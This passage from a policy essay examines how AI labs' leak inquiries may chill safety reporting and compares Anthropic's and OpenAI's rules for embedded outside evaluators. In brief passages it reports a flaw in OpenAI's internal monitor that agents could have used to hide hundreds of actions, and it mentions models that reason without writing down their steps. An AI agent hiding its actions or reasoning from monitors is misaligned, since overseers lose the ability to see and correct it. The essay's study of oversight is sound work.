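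A leak might also make the danger worse. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument for protecting the memo's page on model design, but it does little to justify hiding the nine pages about weak safeguards. McCandlish also said the redacted material was commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

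Employees can reply that a company can't make people say what worries them by ordering them to attend a meeting. Even a small risk of dismissal may keep people quiet, including those who don't believe that the company usually retaliates. If an engineer earns $557,000 a year, the median that Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic, and thinks that an awkward conversation with an evaluator carries a 2% chance of losing a year's pay, her expected loss is about $11,000, and she gains nothing personally by having the conversation.

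The company loses useful information when an employee stays quiet. An engineer who knew which logs mattered, for example, could have saved days for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had so many logs that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

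Vague rules make both problems worse. Executives want employees to ask before sharing anything they are unsure about, but employees may fear that asking will make them suspects.

### What researchers have measured

The most useful evidence would be a survey asking a random sample of each developer's staff whether they would use its reporting channels and what they think would happen if they did. No frontier developer appears to have published such a survey, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

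Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two accounting professors, analysed more than a million internal reports from US public companies, supplied by the hotline company NAVEX. In a 2018 summary they wrote that an increase of one standard deviation in the use of a reporting system, roughly the step from an average company to one in the top sixth, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. This doesn't prove that reporting prevents lawsuits, since good managers might both encourage reports and avoid trouble. Most hotline reports also concern ordinary workplace matters, and lawsuits are a poor measure of the harm that a dangerous model could do. But the study is a good reason not to assume that a company with few reports has few problems, and an AI company's board should worry if safety reports fall after a leak inquiry.

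Surveys on retaliation are harder to interpret. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit, found in 2020 that 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Over the same period, the share of witnesses who reported misconduct rose from 69% to 86%. If retaliation simply silenced people, reporting should have fallen. But the survey measured perceived retaliation, and more reporting gives managers more chances to retaliate.

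Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found a better way to isolate the fear of losing income, using the fact that American states have raised unemployment benefits at different times. When benefits rose, making dismissal less costly for workers, employees filed more complaints with the federal workplace safety agency. Unemployment benefits would hardly matter to an AI engineer, but a rule that protects unvested equity during a dispute might have a similar effect.

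Employees also stay silent for reasons other than fear of punishment. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and 85% could recall at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Their reasons included not wanting to seem like troublemakers and believing that nothing would change. An AI company that promises never to retaliate could therefore still hear few concerns if staff have watched it ignore earlier warnings.

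Security researchers have asked the opposite question, whether trust in the company makes insiders less dangerous. For a 2016 report, Andrew Moore and colleagues at CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, studied three insider incidents and surveyed about two dozen organisations. They looked at how engaged employees were in their jobs, how connected they felt to co-workers, and whether they felt valued and supported by the organisation. Feeling supported had the clearest link with fewer incidents. But the sample was tiny, and an organisation may treat employees worse after an incident, so the cause could run in the other direction. Moore and colleagues recommended that organisations support employees as well as monitor them.

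An experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues suggests why monitoring alone can fail. They gave 200 American employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those told they were under surveillance cheated more, and the researchers concluded that people who feel watched take less responsibility for their own conduct. The stakes were trivial compared with the theft of a model design, so the experiment is not a reason for Google to turn off its transfer logs.

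Kind treatment would probably not have stopped Linwei Ding, who was secretly building his own companies. It's more likely to influence a researcher who has warned three managers, heard nothing back and started thinking about calling a reporter. A harsh or careless investigation could make that researcher more likely to leak.

### Testimony about fear at OpenAI

Mint reports that, after the autumn dismissals, Tomek Korbak said former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties" and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he is in a dispute with the company. He did not say how many colleagues had told him this or what they had stopped doing. But frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm it in public, so their silence doesn't count against his account. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, also spoke of a chilling effect, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that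 speech "will be chilled". These were judgements and predictions that outsiders made in the days after the news.

According to AIWI, OpenAI's exit agreements seem to have put departing staff's equity at risk since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed them. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024 did so anonymously. These facts strongly suggest that OpenAI's staff were afraid to speak, but they were reacting to a contract that put large sums at stake, and a leak investigation may affect people differently.

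By summer 2026 OpenAI seemed more open. Hundreds of its employees signed the letter on slowing AI development, and Korbak publicly praised his freedom to criticise the company a few weeks before it dismissed him. Nobody outside the company can say how much of that openness it has since lost.

OpenAI could check whether the leak inquiry deterred safety reports by comparing the number per month, and the share that were anonymous, before and after 1 October. A fall in reports alone would be ambiguous, because staff had also lived through the Hugging Face break-in and a great deal of bad publicity. If safety reports fell while complaints about pay and managers stayed level, fear of the leak inquiry would be a more convincing explanation. An outside organisation could then ask staff directly in an anonymous survey.

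### Anthropic's default of sharing

Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic published rules for outside evaluators that favour disclosure by default. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their reasoning about the risks. It encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

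Under Anthropic's default, an engineer needs only to check that a subject isn't on a short list of exceptions before she discusses it. If the rule forbade sharing without permission, she would have to find someone with the authority to approve it and later prove that they had.

Model architectures are on that list because Anthropic thinks they are at high risk of leaking. The company has reason to be careful, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier that year and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

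A model's architecture can itself be dangerous, as Mikita Balesni and Ryan Greenblatt warned about models that reason without writing down their steps. Under the default rules, an Anthropic researcher with the same worry could not explain such a design to METR. She might be able to say that a new model writes down half as much of its reasoning as the old one, without saying why. Anthropic could make clear what she may disclose by stating that staff may always describe a design's effect on safety, and by naming one person at METR with whom they may share the other details.

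The arrangement also has three tiers of evaluator, according to Reuters, which could confuse people. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access. Only METR has reached the third tier, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is in the first. An engineer used to speaking freely with METR could easily say too much to a visitor from a lower tier, so each visitor's badge should probably show their tier.

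Anthropic compares the scheme with banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank inspectors have legal powers and federal law protects bank employees who report suspected violations to them. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and an employee who confides in METR relies mainly on Anthropic's promise.

Wide access also doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. METR's November report on Anthropic, work that began before the embedded arrangement, included interviews with the company's researchers. According to a METR statement quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Readers at least knew that something important was missing. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk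 Report (February to March 2026)* opened by stating that, except where noted, none of the four participating companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Such statements place almost no burden on a company and help readers judge how far to trust the rest of a report.

### OpenAI's pilot and its November rules

OpenAI had already tried embedding evaluators before the dismissals. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They could see code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the devices it issued never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot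 review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, not to disclose the redactions independently. METR later said OpenAI had redacted some findings. Both groups expected future evaluations to be more transparent. The secrecy was easier to defend here than in most cases because the report described ways to evade a working security system.

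On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI normally decides in advance which staff an assessor may speak to. If another staff member approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. None of the assessors can read the company's Slack.

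Apollo also can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can look for the gap in the logs. If it lacks access to them and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can't publish the claim, but it may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps mistaken gossip out of a public report, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish evidence that only OpenAI's employees can supply.

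| Arrangement | People and duration | Contact with staff | What the company can keep out of print | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, from October 2026 | Sharing is the default, with listed exceptions | Narrow categories, including model architecture | May challenge redactions publicly |
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood | Two people, three weeks | Some technical staff | Sensitive information, and everything beyond a broad summary | Could not independently disclose redactions |
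| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people, four months | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know about others first | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed | May explain how the limits affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, from early December | Pre-approved researchers | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | May say whether the limits affected its conclusions |

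Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe its own limits as essential. That right may matter a good deal, because researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, think the restrictions could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But Transluce can take disagreements directly to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings, including what the public can't see.

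Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Korbak called that an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

The rules partly meet the dismissed researchers' request for OpenAI to say clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. An employee on the approved list has much better proof of permission than Balesni seems to have had. The rules are also clear for everyone else, but they discourage contact. If involving OpenAI means giving it the employee's name, nobody can approach Apollo in confidence, and a cautious employee won't try. She can still go to the board, the anonymous hotline or a government agency, but none of these replaces talking to an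 expert who can tell her whether her worry makes sense.

Mowshowitz also points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so nobody has asked an assessor to examine how OpenAI treats people who raise concerns.

### Further ways to lower the conflict

| Measure | Main benefit | Main cost |
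|---|---|---|
| Approved channel that keeps messages | Both sides can later prove what someone said | Staff may be less frank if security can read it |
| Advance clearance | Settles doubts before anything leaves the company | Delay, and a chance to suppress criticism |
| Amnesty for promptly reported mistakes | The company learns of a loss while it can still limit the damage | A deliberate leaker may pretend to have made a mistake |
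| Independent ombudsman | A safe place to ask for advice | Limited powers, and uncertain confidentiality in court |
| Published counts of inquiries and outcomes | Staff can judge the company's record | Small numbers may identify people |

A shared channel with the evaluator would have prevented much of the argument about Signal. If the company and the evaluator each keep a copy, neither can secretly change the record, and an employee accused of leaking can point to what she wrote. To keep people frank, the company should require investigators to get written approval for specific dates and subjects before reading the channel. Staff would still need a separate way to talk to lawyers and regulators.

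US intelligence agencies have long required former employees to submit writing about their work for review. Five former officials sued in 2019, arguing that the rules were vague and the reviews slow, but the courts dismissed their case. An AI company could avoid the worst delays by treating a request as approved if nobody answers within three working days. This deadline should apply only to safety material that the author has already stripped of technical detail, because automatic approval would be reckless for model designs. A reviewer who refuses a request should have to mark the passage that contains the secret, since reviewers could otherwise call material confidential just because it is embarrassing.

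Aviation offers a good model for an amnesty. Pilots who break a rule by accident can send a confidential report to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learned. If they report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't fine them or suspend their licence, unless the case involves a crime, an accident or a recent earlier violation. An AI company would need a shorter deadline, perhaps 24 hours, because a recipient can copy a file in seconds. The amnesty shouldn't cover deliberate leaks, repeated carelessness or people who come forward only after investigators call them. If Jasmine Wang reported the sensitive email as promptly as she says, a rule like this would have protected her from punishment for that email, but not for her repeated access to the inbox.

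Useful annual statistics would include the number of leak inquiries opened, people questioned, personal phones examined, and people disciplined or cleared. The board should also see how many of those disciplined had previously raised a safety concern. Suppose 10% of all staff had raised one, compared with 60% of those dismissed after leak inquiries. Some of the gap could have reasons other than retaliation, because safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most people do. A fairer comparison would be with other safety researchers who broke similar rules.

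An ombudsman hears problems in confidence and helps people decide what to do about them, but doesn't run an investigation. This may be the most useful service on the list for an engineer who wonders whether her summary for METR gives away too much. The Right to Warn signatories proposed something similar, an independent expert organisation. But a company can't promise that the conversation will stay secret. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to exempt an aircraft maker's ombudsman from producing records in an employee's lawsuit. Telling an ombudsman may also not count as a protected disclosure under section 1102.5, because an ombudsman usually can't investigate or correct the problem. An ombudsman should therefore begin by telling a worried employee where to send a report that the law will protect.
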